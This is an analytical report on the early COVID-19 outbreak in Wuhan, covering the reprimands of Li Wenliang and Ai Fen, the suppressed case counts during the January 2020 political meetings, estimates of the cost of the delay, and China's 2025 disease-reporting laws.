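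More than 230 of the hospital's 4,000 medical staff caught the disease, the highest rate of any hospital in Wuhan, according to Caixin's *Reprimand of Whistleblower Doctor ‘Inappropriate,’ Investigator Says* (2020), which attributes this partly to officials restricting information. Ai believed that her emergency department suffered less than others because its staff knew to protect themselves. But ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*, which translates other parts of the interview, gives 40 infections there, nearly a fifth of the department's staff, compared with about 6 percent for the whole hospital. That may reflect the number of sick people it treated, which reached 1,523 on 21 January alone. The deaths fit her argument better, because the four staff members who had died by 9 March included Li and a senior colleague from the eye department, as well as Jiang Xueqing,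 all from departments with less reason to expect the virus.

On 21 February Ai met one of the hospital's leaders. She hoped for an apology but did not dare to ask for one. Censors deleted her interview soon after it appeared, and readers got around them by reposting it in emoji, Morse code and ancient Chinese script.

### Illness and death

On 6 January Li treated an 82-year-old eye patient who developed a fever the next day and later tested positive for the virus. Li had a fever by 10 January, was admitted to the hospital where he worked on the 12th, and moved to intensive care on the 23rd. The hospital could not test for the virus until the 27th, and his first test, a day later, was negative. A second test on 31 January was positive. That day, a month after his original warning, he publicly posted an account of the reprimand on Weibo, a microblogging site.

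Li's condition deteriorated sharply on the evening of 6 February. A state-run newspaper reported his death at around 9:30 p.m., but the hospital announced after midnight that doctors were still trying to save him. It then gave the time of death as 2:58 a.m. on 7 February. Hong Kong Free Press (2020) reported that many people suspected managers had ordered doctors to keep trying to revive him after he had died. The investigators found that doctors had used chest compressions from about 7:20 p.m. and later borrowed an artificial lung machine from another hospital because their only one was in use. They attributed the long effort to his colleagues' wish to save someone so young.

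His death prompted widespread grief and anger, with open demands for freedom of speech. Censors removed many of the posts. Hundreds of people a day were still commenting on his Weibo page more than a month later.

### The Commission's investigation

The National Supervisory Commission announced its inquiry on the day Li died, and its team reached Wuhan on 8 February. The investigators interviewed officials from the city's party committee, government, propaganda department, police, and health and internet authorities. They collected more than 240 working documents.

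The investigators concluded that Li had not meant to disturb public order and that his warning had helped draw attention to the epidemic. They also noted that he had not verified the information and that some of it was inaccurate. They judged that the police had issued the letter improperly and followed irregular procedures. The officer who questioned Li, surnamed Hu, had signed the letter for himself and for an absent colleague, surnamed Xu. The other person in the room was an auxiliary officer.

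The Commission recommended that the police withdraw the letter and discipline those responsible. The Wuhan police did so within hours and apologized to Li's family, which suggests they knew the findings in advance. According to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020), Hu received a warning and the station's deputy chief, Yang Li, received a demerit.

But the investigators did not say who had ordered the police to act. They wrote only that the police had followed the city's "arrangements" for controlling the outbreak, although the investigators had interviewed officials in every department likely to know who gave the order. The deputy head of a neighborhood police station is unlikely to have started a campaign that the city's police force announced publicly and national television broadcast.

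In the accompanying question-and-answer article, the interviewer asked whether the police had lawfully reprimanded Li "and others". The answer covered only Li, and described the letter as improper without addressing whether it was lawful. Its lawfulness matters because the offense of spreading rumors requires intent, and the Commission had just found that Li had none.

The investigators were also gentle with the hospital. They found that it had not punished Li, changed his shifts or revoked his license. They described his self-criticism only as written material about the matter, and did not mention Ai's reprimand or the orders to her staff, although her interview had appeared earlier that month. They did promise that the authorities would investigate further the slow responses and poor performance of other offices.

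### An error corrected, or blame kept local

In the official account, the police mishandled one doctor and the state corrected the mistake. China Daily's *Probe finds reprimand of doctor inappropriate* presents the police inquiry as lawful, because the infectious disease law strictly controls who may release information, and treats only the reprimand as a mistake. The health ministry had already honored Li on 4 March, and the authorities declared him a martyr in April. The Commission also accused unnamed "hostile forces" of portraying him as a hero who opposed the system, and stressed that he was a party member.

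David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism and propaganda, sees this as the party claiming Li for itself. He compares it with the party's treatment of Hu Yaobang, a reformist leader whose centenary it celebrated in 2015 without mentioning his reforms. The China Project's *CCP report on death of Dr. Li Wenliang scapegoats Wuhan police* says the report on Li's death made scapegoats of the local police.

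The Commission was right that Li was not a dissident, and the apology was a real concession, one Ai never received. But the critics are more convincing about responsibility. The investigation corrected one letter but left in place the rule behind it, that a doctor needs official permission to warn people. Another doctor in Li's position could infer that the state might eventually forgive him if he turned out to be right and the public was angry enough.

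### Citizen reporters

The authorities treated people who set out to inform the public much more harshly. A video blogger named Chen reported from Wuhan in late January and early February, and Reporters Without Borders (RSF) quotes him as saying that he feared both the virus in front of him and the power of the state behind him. Zhang Zhan, who posted firsthand accounts from the city, was sentenced to four years in prison in December 2020 for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", according to Reuters (2025). She was released in May 2024, but police detained her again that August after she traveled to Gansu province to support other activists, according to Human Rights in China's *Zhang Zhan Judgment Accuses Her of "Picking Quarrels and Provoking Trouble"*. On 19 September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced her to four more years on the same charge after a closed trial, where the authorities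 turned away diplomats from at least seven countries, according to RSF's *China*. The Committee to Protect Journalists' profile *Zhang Zhan* still listed her as serving that sentence in August 2026. Her first conviction was punishment for her reporting on COVID-19, and no official body has withdrawn it or apologized. Her second followed later activism, so it was not simply further punishment for that reporting.

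## The Wuhan and Hubei meetings, 6 to 20 January 2020

Wuhan's two sessions opened on 6 January 2020, three days after police reprimanded Li Wenliang. The city's health commission published nothing about the outbreak for the next five days, then said for six days that there were no new cases. Patients kept arriving at the city's hospitals. By 14 January national health officials were privately telling the provinces to prepare for a pandemic, but they did not warn the public until the 20th.

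### The meetings and the newspapers

China Media Project's *Questions for Hubei's Delegates* (2020) gives the dates of four overlapping meetings. Wuhan's political consultative conference met from 6 to 10 January and its people's congress from 7 to 10 January. The provincial conference, also held in Wuhan, met from 11 to 15 January, and the provincial congress from 12 to 17 January. More than 2,300 delegates attended. The provincial meetings began the day after the city meetings ended, although the Congressional Research Service places 11 January, when the health commission resumed its bulletins, between the two sets of meetings.

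The China Media Project also reviewed how four Hubei newspapers covered the meetings. The newspapers devoted 148 pages to them, not counting front pages on the openings and closings or pages that reprinted government work reports. Most of this coverage praised the achievements of 2019 and looked forward to 2020. The reviewers found no discussion of the outbreak at either the city or the provincial meetings.

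Elsewhere in their pages, the newspapers did print the health commission's notices about the pneumonia. One notice appeared in the city's party newspaper on the day the Wuhan meetings opened, so delegates could easily have read it. Some must have known much more. The city's consultative conference included 16 delegates from health care, among them staff of Union Hospital, which had reportedly turned a floor into an isolation ward by 31 December. The provincial conference had 26 medical delegates, including some from Li's hospital, as well as the party secretary of the provincial health commission.

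A review of newspapers shows that the public record of the meetings omitted the outbreak, though it cannot show what these people said in private or what reporters left out. Mayor Zhou Xianwang's work report called for stronger control of epidemic diseases, but news coverage did not connect this to the outbreak in his city. Officials usually draft such reports well in advance, which might explain why the text did not mention a disease discovered in late December, but not why nobody raised the subject over 12 days of meetings.

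### The official count, day by day

Several sources record the Wuhan health commission's bulletins. WHO's *Novel Coronavirus* (2020), a notice issued on 12 January, lists bulletins for 3, 5 and 11 January and none in between. *One dead from novel coronavirus* (2020), a Hong Kong government news report, relays the count for 11 January. CGTN's *Local authority* (2020) relays the count for 12 January, and *1 Wuhan-related case recorded* (2020), also from Hong Kong, relays the count for 13 January. The Congressional Research Service covers the remaining days.

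Nobody has a reliable daily count of actual infections for these weeks, so the last column of the table lists specific cases and events. The public learned about most of them only later.

| Date | Political event | Official count in Wuhan | What is now known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Eve of the city meetings | 59 cases of unexplained pneumonia | 114 people whose cases laboratories later confirmed had fallen ill by 1 January |
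| 6 January | City consultative conference opens | No bulletin | Four patients whom the city did not announce until 18 January fell ill between 5 and 8 January |
| 7 January | City congress opens; top party leaders meet in Beijing | No bulletin | A patient who later infected 14 medical workers has surgery at Union Hospital |
| 8 January | City meetings continue | No bulletin | An infected traveler from Wuhan lands in Bangkok |
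| 9 January | City meetings continue | No bulletin | Provincial officials reportedly delete two cases from the direct reporting system |
| 10 January | City meetings close | No bulletin | At least one of the four unannounced patients is already in hospital |
| 11 January | Provincial consultative conference opens | 41 confirmed, 1 death, none new since 3 January | At least seven doctors have caught the virus |
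| 12 January | Provincial congress opens | 41, none new | Li Wenliang enters hospital |
| 13 January | Provincial meetings continue; top party leaders meet in Beijing | 41, none new | Thailand confirms its first case, and a second infected traveler lands in Bangkok |
| 14 January | Provincial meetings continue; national health officials hold a closed teleconference | 41, none new | The health minister tells provinces to prepare for a pandemic |
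| 15 January | Provincial consultative conference closes | 41, none new | The China CDC begins its highest level of emergency response; an infected traveler returns to the United States |
| 16 January | Provincial congress continues | 41, none new | Japan confirms a case; experts in Wuhan confirm the four patients |
| 17 January | Provincial congress closes | 45, 2 deaths, in a bulletin posted after midnight | Thailand reports its second case |
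| 18 January | Baibuting neighborhood holds its banquet | 45 | A team of senior national experts arrives in the evening |
| 19 January | National experts visit a hospital and the Wuhan CDC | 62, 2 deaths | The health ministry confirms a case in Shenzhen, in a traveler who fell ill on 3 January |
| 20 January | Xi Jinping and Zhong Nanshan speak publicly about the virus | 198, 3 deaths | At least 15 medical workers in Wuhan have caught the virus |

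The fall from 59 cases to 41 may have an innocent explanation, since the first figure counted patients with unexplained pneumonia and the second counted those who had tested positive for the new virus. But the commission also said no new cases had occurred since 3 January, so residents could reasonably conclude the outbreak was ending.

The next four cases disproved that claim. Avian Flu Diary's *Wuhan Health Commission Adds 4 New Coronavirus Cases (n=45)* (2020) reproduces a translation of the bulletins dated 17 January. The four men fell ill between 5 and 8 January, entered hospital between 8 and 13 January, and were confirmed as cases on the 16th. The city published the cases at 12:10 a.m. on the 18th. Confirmation came three to eight days after admission, and publication more than a day after that. At that pace, a patient admitted when the provincial meetings opened could easily have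 stayed out of the count until they closed.

### How the count stayed at 41

A patient entered the official count only after meeting a strict definition, testing positive and getting the approval of several groups of experts. The health ministry issued its first national case definition on 15 January but did not initially publish it. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, could not find the definition that Wuhan had used before then to identify the first 41 cases. Researchers at the same university had tried to reconstruct it at the time, in *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections*. They understood that a patient had to meet all of these conditions:

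- a fever
- X-ray evidence of pneumonia
- a normal or low white blood cell count, or a low count of one type of white cell
- no improvement after three days of antibiotics
- a recent visit to Wuhan, or direct or indirect exposure to a wet market there
- a sample that tested positive for the virus and whose whole genome confirmed the result

The first four conditions closely resemble the broad criteria for pneumonia of unknown cause that hospitals had used since 2004. Officials had added two more conditions, which made the definition very narrow. It excluded anyone who had only a mild illness or who recovered while taking antibiotics.

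The requirement for a link to the Huanan market probably mattered most in deciding whom doctors tested. About 30 percent of the first 41 patients reported no exposure to the market, so officials in Wuhan cannot have applied the rule without exception, although they have faced much criticism for counting only patients connected to the market. The national case definition of 15 January also accepted any link to Wuhan, which every resident of the city had. But if doctors mainly looked for the disease in people connected to the market, they would mainly have found it in those people, and *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* noted this possible bias.

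Testing was another obstacle. Sequencing a whole genome takes much more work than a PCR test, which detects short stretches of a virus's genetic material. The Wuhan Institute of Virology and other institutions had developed test kits by 10 January, and according to the Congressional Research Service all suspected patients in the city were tested that day. How many people this covered depended on who counted as a suspected patient. Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* reports that national authorities began to distribute approved kits across the country and relax the criteria only after the case in Thailand. The four cases that ended the run of days with no new reported cases were identified with kits issued by the national authorities.

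Expert groups from the national, provincial and city levels then had to agree on each case. For the same four patients, they jointly assessed the symptoms, history of exposure and laboratory results. Caution was reasonable because laboratories had named the wrong cause early in both outbreaks, but the procedure also let any of the three levels of government delay a case's confirmation.

These restrictions also made the evidence on transmission look more reassuring than it was. By 12 January, health workers had traced 763 close contacts of the confirmed patients and reported no infections among them. More than half of the contacts were medical workers. But nobody traced the contacts of patients who were missing from the count, and at least seven doctors were already infected by then.

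The China CDC also registered no cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, according to internal bulletins seen by the Associated Press, while hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. The reporters could not tell whether local officials had failed to report the cases or national officials had failed to record them.

The ministry changed the case definition on 18 January. Patients no longer had to fail antibiotic treatment, and a PCR test could confirm the diagnosis. Tsang and colleagues estimate that this increased the share of infections that officials detected about sevenfold. They attribute the whole increase to the new definition, although more test kits also arrived in the same days and officials began paying more attention. Either way, the rise in reported cases from 45 to 198 in three days mostly reflected better counting of an outbreak that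 was already large.

The models' estimates differ, but all imply that officials missed most cases. Tsang and colleagues estimate that 92 percent of cases went undetected before 23 January. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that officials detected and reported about 3.5 percent before 19 January. Tsang and colleagues' estimate of 11,000 infections in Wuhan by New Year's Day deserves less confidence because it multiplies a small number of known cases by three uncertain factors. A new disease with many mild cases is hard to detect anywhere, so a low detection rate is not in itself evidence of concealment.

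Undercounting also continued after the meetings. CNN's *The Wuhan files*, based on leaked documents from Hubei's CDC, reports that provincial authorities internally listed 5,918 newly detected cases on 10 February, more than double the number of confirmed cases they made public. The internal figure combined several categories of case, so part of the gap was again due to differing definitions.

### A case in Thailand and a closed teleconference

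On 13 January Thailand confirmed that a traveler from Wuhan had the virus. She had visited a market in the city, but not the Huanan market. Her case was hard to reconcile with reports that the outbreak had infected 41 people and stopped ten days earlier.

The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the national health ministry, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. The Associated Press obtained a memo about it from an anonymous medical source and confirmed the contents with two other people in public health. According to the memo, Ma called the outbreak "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003" and thought it likely to become a major public health event. The memo also states that clusters of cases suggested the disease could spread between people, that the Thai case had changed the situation significantly, and that all areas must prepare for a pandemic.

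On 15 January the China CDC began its highest level of emergency response and assigned its leaders to 14 working groups, including ones for funding, training and laboratories. The provincial congress was still meeting in Wuhan when the agency told Hubei to check temperatures at transport hubs and reduce large public gatherings. In 63 pages of instructions to the provinces, the health ministry told hospitals to open fever clinics, staff to wear protective gear, and health officials across the country to look for suspected cases. The ministry marked the instructions as internal and barred officials from putting them online.

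Public statements were much calmer. On 15 January Li Qun, who headed the China CDC's emergency center, told state television that the risk of sustained transmission between people was low. The same day, the China CDC put him in charge of a group preparing emergency plans.

The authorities did partly disclose the possibility of transmission between people. Also on the 15th, Wuhan's health commission said that it could not rule this out, although it considered the risk of sustained spread low (Wang 2020, *Wuhan enhances virus monitoring*, China Daily). A ministry official had told visiting experts from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao much the same in the preceding two days, so the public and private statements about whether transmission was possible were fairly close. The important difference was that provincial officials heard that they should prepare for a possible pandemic, while the public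 heard that the risk was low and the count had not changed.

Scientific uncertainty is therefore a poor explanation for the silence. Ma ordered preparations without proof of sustained transmission, and the public could have avoided crowds or postponed trips on the same evidence. According to the Associated Press, more than 3,000 people caught the virus between the teleconference and the public warning. That estimate is based on infection data compiled later, which probably miss many mild cases.

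### What the memo shows about motive

The memo is strong evidence that secrecy was deliberate by mid-January, but weaker evidence of why. Ma told officials to unite around Xi and made clear that political considerations and social stability were priorities in the long lead-up to the national two sessions in March. He did not say that the meetings were a reason to keep the public uninformed. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, told the Associated Press that the need for stability before the meetings was strong. He guessed, plausibly, that leaders wanted to wait and see what happened.

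The memo also states that Ma was passing on instructions from Xi, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice Premier Sun Chunlan, but does not specify them. The top leadership was therefore involved by 14 January, but it may have ordered silence, or ordered preparations and left publicity to the ministry.

Xi has claimed that he was involved even earlier. In a speech of 3 February, which the party published on 15 February, he said he had demanded action against the new disease at a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee on 7 January. The Congressional Research Service points out that state media reports of the meeting at the time did not mention the disease. Neither did reports of the committee's meeting on 13 January, which discussed preparations for the national two sessions. The speech may have been meant to show that Xi had acted early, but it also implies that he knew of the danger for almost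 two weeks before he said anything in public. *People's Daily*, the party newspaper that officials read for signs of what leaders consider important, did not mention the epidemic until 21 January.

Some health experts defend the delay. Ray Yip, who once headed the US disease-control agency's office in China, told the Associated Press that officials might not have said the right thing but were doing the right thing, and that waiting until 20 January was not unreasonable. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, warned that officials who raise an alarm too early can lose credibility they need later. This risk is real, but officials could have avoided it by telling the public, as they had told the provinces, that the evidence was incomplete and people should take precautions. Instead they offered reassurance, which also damages credibility when it proves wrong.

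### The banquet and the warning

On 18 January the Baibuting neighborhood in Wuhan held its twentieth annual potluck banquet for the Lunar New Year. The neighborhood had more than 40,000 households, and tens of thousands of people took part. Three days earlier, the China CDC had told Hubei to reduce large gatherings, and the city's health commission had acknowledged that the virus might pass between people.

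Zhou, the mayor, said on state television that the banquet went ahead because of a judgment that transmission between people was limited. That was the official position, so the organizers may have believed it. But the judgment relied on a case count and contact tracing that missed most infections. Observers later blamed the banquet for spreading the virus, although nobody seems to have measured how many people caught it there.

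A team of six senior experts led by Zhong Nanshan reached Wuhan that evening. On the 19th they heard from city health officials and visited a hospital and the Wuhan CDC, then flew to Beijing. They briefed the State Council the next morning. Early that evening Zhong announced on television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected medical workers. At 7:27 p.m. Xinhua reported Xi's instruction that officials must give priority to stopping the virus and release information promptly. The ministry also gave the disease a legal classification that allowed mandatory isolation and quarantine.

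The official position had barely changed for two weeks when the experts reversed it after about a day in Wuhan. They probably discovered little that local doctors didn't already know, but their authority and direct access to the State Council let them say it publicly.

### The officials' defense

Zhou's best-known defense came in a nationally televised interview in late January, when he said that the infectious disease law prevented the city from releasing information without permission from higher authorities. He had a point, because the law gave cities no power to announce outbreaks. It was also unusual for a serving mayor to suggest on state television that his superiors shared the blame.

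But the law explains only part of what happened. Wuhan's health commission had published bulletins on 31 December, 3 January and 5 January, so it evidently had permission to publish something. The law did not require it to claim there were no new cases. The mayor could also have cancelled the banquet without permission to announce an epidemic.

The national government defended its response as open, prompt and responsible in a June 2020 white paper, *Fighting COVID-19*. It described the 14 January teleconference as a warning about a disease whose transmission was still very uncertain. The health ministry similarly told the Associated Press that it had called the teleconference because of the Thai case and the coming holiday travel. Both accounts are credible about the internal response, but neither explains why the ministry kept its instructions secret while officials publicly played down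 the danger.

The government's actions after 20 January are the strongest evidence in its favor. At 2 a.m. on the 23rd, Wuhan announced that it would stop public transport and close its airport and railway stations to departing passengers from 10 a.m. Other cities in Hubei began locking down the same day. Tsang and colleagues estimate that after these measures, every 100 infected people passed the virus to fewer than 50 others on average, so the epidemic shrank rapidly. But Wuhan's lockdown came two days before the Lunar New Year, after millions of residents had left the city for the holiday.

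### Dismissals and an outside judgment

The party removed the two most senior officials of Hubei's health commission on 11 February. Two days later it replaced Ma Guoqiang, Wuhan's party secretary, and Jiang Chaoliang, the provincial party secretary. Jiang's successor was Ying Yong, the mayor of Shanghai and an associate of Xi.

Other officials closer to the events kept their jobs, at least for a time. In May 2020 the Congressional Research Service still listed Zhou as mayor, Wang Xiaodong as governor of Hubei, and Zhang Hongxing as head of the Wuhan health commission, which had issued the bulletins. The party evidently punished the political leaders of the province and city more than the officials responsible for the published figures. It may also have wanted to keep experienced administrators in place during an emergency.

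WHO set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response at the request of its member states. In a progress report of January 2021, the Panel concluded that both local and national health authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. It also criticized other countries, many of which did little in February 2020 after China's warning and WHO's declaration of an international emergency. Their inaction weakens any claim that an earlier Chinese warning would have stopped the pandemic, though it does not excuse the delay in Wuhan.

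### What earlier action might have saved

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known estimate of the harm caused by delay. One of its authors worked at the Wuhan CDC. Its model simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities. For each day, the model divided a city's residents into people who could catch the virus, people incubating it, people who were infectious, and people who had recovered or been removed. It used the movements of smartphone users to estimate how infected travelers carried the virus between cities.

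The model included three kinds of measures: restrictions on travel between cities, faster detection and isolation of cases, and reduced contact within cities. The researchers first reproduced the actual epidemic, which they estimated at about 114,000 cases in mainland China by 29 February. They then simulated starting all three measures earlier or later.

| Timing of the measures | Estimated effect on cases by 29 February | Cities affected |
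|---|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95 percent fewer | 61 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86 percent fewer | 130 |
| One week earlier | 66 percent fewer | 192 |
| As they happened | About 114,000 cases | 308 |
| One week later | 3 times as many | Not given |
| Two weeks later | 7 times as many | Not given |
| Three weeks later | 18 times as many | Not given |

The one-week estimate, which is the most relevant to the six days of silence, implies about 75,000 fewer cases, with a plausible range of 50 to 82 percent fewer. But the researchers assumed that all the measures, including the lockdown, began a week earlier, not just a public warning. If officials had warned the public on 14 January but still waited nine days to close the city, the benefit would probably have been smaller. The Associated Press blurs this distinction by citing the estimate as the effect of warning people a week earlier.

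The larger reductions are also less realistic. On 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, laboratories were only beginning to sequence the virus and doctors had no approved test. Doctors could have isolated patients with unexplained pneumonia, but they could not have detected cases as efficiently as in February. The 95 percent figure is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a measure of the harm caused by any particular official's decision.

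Lai and colleagues also note that their model may miss mild and symptomless infections because they based it on patients with symptoms in the early outbreak. They add that the phone data underrepresented some groups, particularly children, and that the weather may have contributed to the decline. Tsang and colleagues estimate 232,000 cases by 20 February under a broader case definition, about twice the Lai group's estimate for a slightly later date. The percentages are more reliable than the totals because they depend mainly on how fast the virus was spreading. Cases were growing exponentially in January, so a week's delay then led to far more infections than a week's delay would have once the epidemic was under control.

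## Reporting reforms since 2020

Xi Jinping began calling for changes to disease control within two weeks of the Wuhan lockdown. China had a biosecurity law by October 2020 and a new national administration for disease control by May 2021. But the two laws that deal most directly with what went wrong in Wuhan took effect only in September and November 2025. The best-known tests of Chinese outbreak reporting since 2020 predate both, so they are poor evidence of how these two laws work.

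### Xi's instructions and the first measures

At party meetings on 5 and 14 February 2020, Xi called the epidemic a major test of China's system of government. According to Yang, Xi acknowledged that there had been "confusion and disorder" in some localities and that officials had reversed some policies within a day. He described the remedy as repairing weak links, closing loopholes and building capacity, but did not discuss why local officials might want to hold back bad news.

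Xi asked for a revised infectious disease law, faster passage of a biosecurity law, and a single command system whose orders would run smoothly across the vertical and territorial lines of authority. Within weeks, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) planned to write or revise 17 laws in 2020 and 2021, with 13 more to follow. It had already banned eating wild land animals on 24 February. In May 2020 the government admitted in a construction plan that the epidemic had exposed institutional problems as well as shortages. But officials first built laboratories and hospitals, which they could finish quickly and needed for the zero-COVID policy of suppressing every outbreak.

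In October 2020 the health ministry published a draft revision of the infectious disease law that already contained most of the important ideas on reporting that became law five years later. Officials therefore did not need those years to work out what had gone wrong. The draft made the direct reporting system a legal requirement, tried to cover suspected diseases of uncertain cause, protected people who reported lawfully and banned interference with their reports. It also gave local governments more power to warn the public and disclose data.

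The Biosecurity Law passed the same month and took effect in April 2021. It passed quickly partly because legislators had begun reviewing it in October 2019, before the outbreak. It covers laboratory safety, genetic resources and invasive species as well as epidemics, and requires better systems for monitoring, warning and reporting. It also makes biosecurity part of national security. That gives top leaders a stronger reason to demand early reports, but it could make officials more cautious about sharing them with the public or foreigners.

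### A new administration with local branches

The National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, unveiled in May 2021, has some of the authority that the China CDC lacked. It took over the health ministry's powers to manage disease control and supervise public health, and it leads the professional work of local CDCs. It has 170 administrative posts, compared with the ministry's 464. But it remains under the ministry and ranks half a step below it.

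Local reorganization took much longer. Vice Premier Sun Chunlan told officials to keep working under the old arrangements during the transition to avoid disrupting epidemic control. Hubei did not open a disease control bureau until May 2023, and national officials reported that bureaus at every level were complete only in September 2024. The change was therefore largely confined to Beijing for most of the zero-COVID period.

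The local bureaus still belong to local governments. In *中国传染病防控预警机制探究*, a study of why the warning system failed in Wuhan, Hua Sheng, Cai Qian and colleagues had recommended vertical management from Beijing, which would take local governments out of the reporting chain. Their model has a central and a local government whose interests differ because much of the harm from an outbreak falls outside the place where it starts. The greater that outside harm, the stronger the case for vertical management. Clear legal duties and heavy penalties can make local control workable, but officials may discount the threat of punishment because outbreaks are so rare. Lawmakers kept local control and relied on clearer duties and penalties, which the model suggests will deter officials less than they appear to.

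### Why the main laws came only in 2025

The infectious disease law was on the legislature's agenda every year from 2021 to 2023, so it remained a priority. The State Council discussed the draft in January 2021 and sent it back for more work. Yang thinks the main reason for the delay was that the law was supposed to record the lessons of China's COVID policy, which kept changing. The leadership was also preoccupied with zero-COVID, its collapse and the 2022 party congress. Officials celebrating their success against the virus had little wish to examine early mistakes.

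The later history of the draft supports this explanation. The State Council approved it in July 2023, seven months after China abandoned zero-COVID, and the NPC Standing Committee first reviewed it that October. *April 2025*, a newsletter on the Chinese legislature (Changhao, 2025), notes that this first version still included health codes, travel codes and mass testing. Legislators later deleted them to balance epidemic control against the economy. If the law had passed in 2021, it would probably have made permanent several measures that the government soon gave up.

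Wang Hesheng, who headed the disease control administration, presented the draft to legislators. He said COVID-19 had exposed shortcomings in monitoring and early warning, and that the law would build on China's successful experience in controlling the epidemic. He did not mention Wuhan or say who had failed to report what.

The Standing Committee passed the law on 30 April 2025 after 18 months of review, which Changhao calls unusually long. Yang suggests that China slowed the final stage to keep the law consistent with a new international pandemic agreement, whose negotiators had finished their draft two weeks earlier. The dates fit, but this could explain only the last part of the delay. On 12 September the committee passed the Public Health Emergency Response Law, which covers mass poisonings and other emergencies as well as epidemics.

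### What the two laws changed

The table compares the 2004 law from the National People's Congress with the revised infectious disease law, which took effect on 1 September 2025, and the emergency response law, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

| Subject | 2004 law | 2025 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a new or unexplained disease | Left to government rules | Two hours, through the direct reporting system |
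| Strictest controls on a disease of unknown cause | Needed the State Council's approval | A county government may start them and inform the level above at the same time |
| Interference with reporting | Offices with a duty to report could not conceal, falsify or delay | Nobody may interfere |
| False alarms | No specific protection | No legal liability if an investigation rules out an outbreak or emergency |
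| Figures during an outbreak | The health ministry, or provinces it authorized | Disease control departments from county level up; the national administration if the disease crosses provincial borders |
| Early warnings to the public | National and provincial authorities | Governments from county level up |

The two-hour deadline is the smallest of these changes, because the 2003 regulation already contained it. Lawmakers have now written it into the infectious disease law and required reports to be made online. The local CDC then has two hours to check a report and pass it to the local health and disease control departments and to the CDC above it. The departments must immediately inform their own government, the next level up and the national authorities. For known diseases in the two less dangerous classes, the reporting deadline is 24 hours.

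In Wuhan, the reporting deadline mattered less than the threshold for reporting a cluster. The emergency law lowers that threshold by requiring hospitals to report an emergency that "may" be occurring, but it lets the health ministry set the list of reportable situations. If the ministry again requires severe cases or a failed expert consultation, hospitals could still wait for days without breaking the law.

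The emergency law also requires testing laboratories to report to their local CDC within two hours. Under this rule, Vision Medicals, which identified the new coronavirus in December 2019, would apparently have had to tell the CDC in its home city of Guangzhou, which did not answer to Wuhan's mayor. This could be one of the more useful changes, since hospitals often send unusual samples to companies in other cities.

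In 2024 legislators added sudden outbreaks of unknown cause to the law's basic definition and called them a focus of the revision. Local governments can now isolate patients and trace contacts as they would for plague, though a higher government can cancel the measures if it disagrees. Yang considers this change perhaps the most direct legal correction to the hesitation in Wuhan. It would have helped less with the belief that patients were catching the virus only at the market, because officials who think they understand how a disease spreads may see no need for emergency powers.

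### Interference and its penalties

The Ministry of Health's 2003 rules already forbade telling others to conceal or delay a report, but the new ban covers any interference by anyone. The district CDC official who told Wuhan Central Hospital to wait for notice before reporting could have claimed to be following procedure, but under the new ban the same instruction looks like a clear violation.

The penalties are less impressive, and they fall more heavily on technical staff than on their political superiors. Under the infectious disease law, a local government that conceals an epidemic or interferes with a report is ordered to correct itself and publicly criticized. Its leaders face personal sanctions only if the circumstances are serious, while CDC staff directly responsible for the same conduct face sanctions in every case and can lose their professional licenses. The 2004 law also treated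 technical staff more harshly.

The emergency law does not require serious circumstances before higher authorities punish local leaders, but it gives priority to the infectious disease law's special provisions on major epidemics. A mayor accused of concealment could therefore argue that the infectious disease law's milder rule applies. Changhao pointed out in 2025 that the draft emergency law overlapped confusingly with the infectious disease law, and the final text did not fully remove the overlap.

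### Who may tell the public

Wuhan's mayor said in January 2020 that he could not release information without permission. The revised law largely removes that defense. During an outbreak, a county or city disease control department must promptly publish the name of the disease, where it has spread, and the numbers of confirmed cases, suspected cases and deaths. The national administration takes over if the outbreak crosses provincial borders.

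For the first time, the law also lets CDCs issue public "health risk tips" based on their own monitoring. Trial rules on epidemic warnings, which the disease control administration issued on 30 July 2025, distinguish these tips from alerts and formal warnings. Disease control departments send alerts to hospitals, other agencies and regions at risk. For a formal warning, they ask the health authorities to propose one, and the government at that level decides whether to issue it. A CDC that suspected a new coronavirus could therefore advise people to wear masks, but its local government would have to declare any emergency.

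Local departments, whose superiors include the mayor, still have the duty to publish, and the national administration sets the detailed rules on what they publish. Both laws also require authorities to correct "false or incomplete" information. Legislators added this requirement to the infectious disease law after some of them asked for a way to stop false reports from disrupting the economy and society. Health departments can reasonably be expected to correct rumors, but in the first days of an outbreak almost all information is incomplete, including the government's own.

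### Would the laws have protected Li Wenliang?

Both laws now protect people who report in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong. China Daily's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025) says that under the emergency law, people whose reports turn out not to concern an emergency "will not be held legally accountable". The infectious disease law also provides for rewards for promptly finding and reporting a new or unexplained disease.

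Li would probably not have qualified for the immunity, because it covers reports and he wrote to former classmates in a chat group. Under the infectious disease law, people are supposed to report to a nearby hospital, a CDC or a disease control department, and the emergency law adds local governments and other responsible authorities. Neither law extends the immunity to warnings among friends or colleagues.

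Both laws also allow fines of up to 1,000 yuan for individuals who deliberately invent or spread false information about an outbreak, as well as police penalties and prosecution. The fines require intent, which should protect someone like Li, but police reprimanded him in 2020 for an offense that also required intent.

Ai Fen had a better claim to immunity, because she had first told the responsible offices in her hospital. But the immunity refers only to legal liability. The hospital itself reprimanded her, and neither law explicitly protects doctors from discipline by their own managers.

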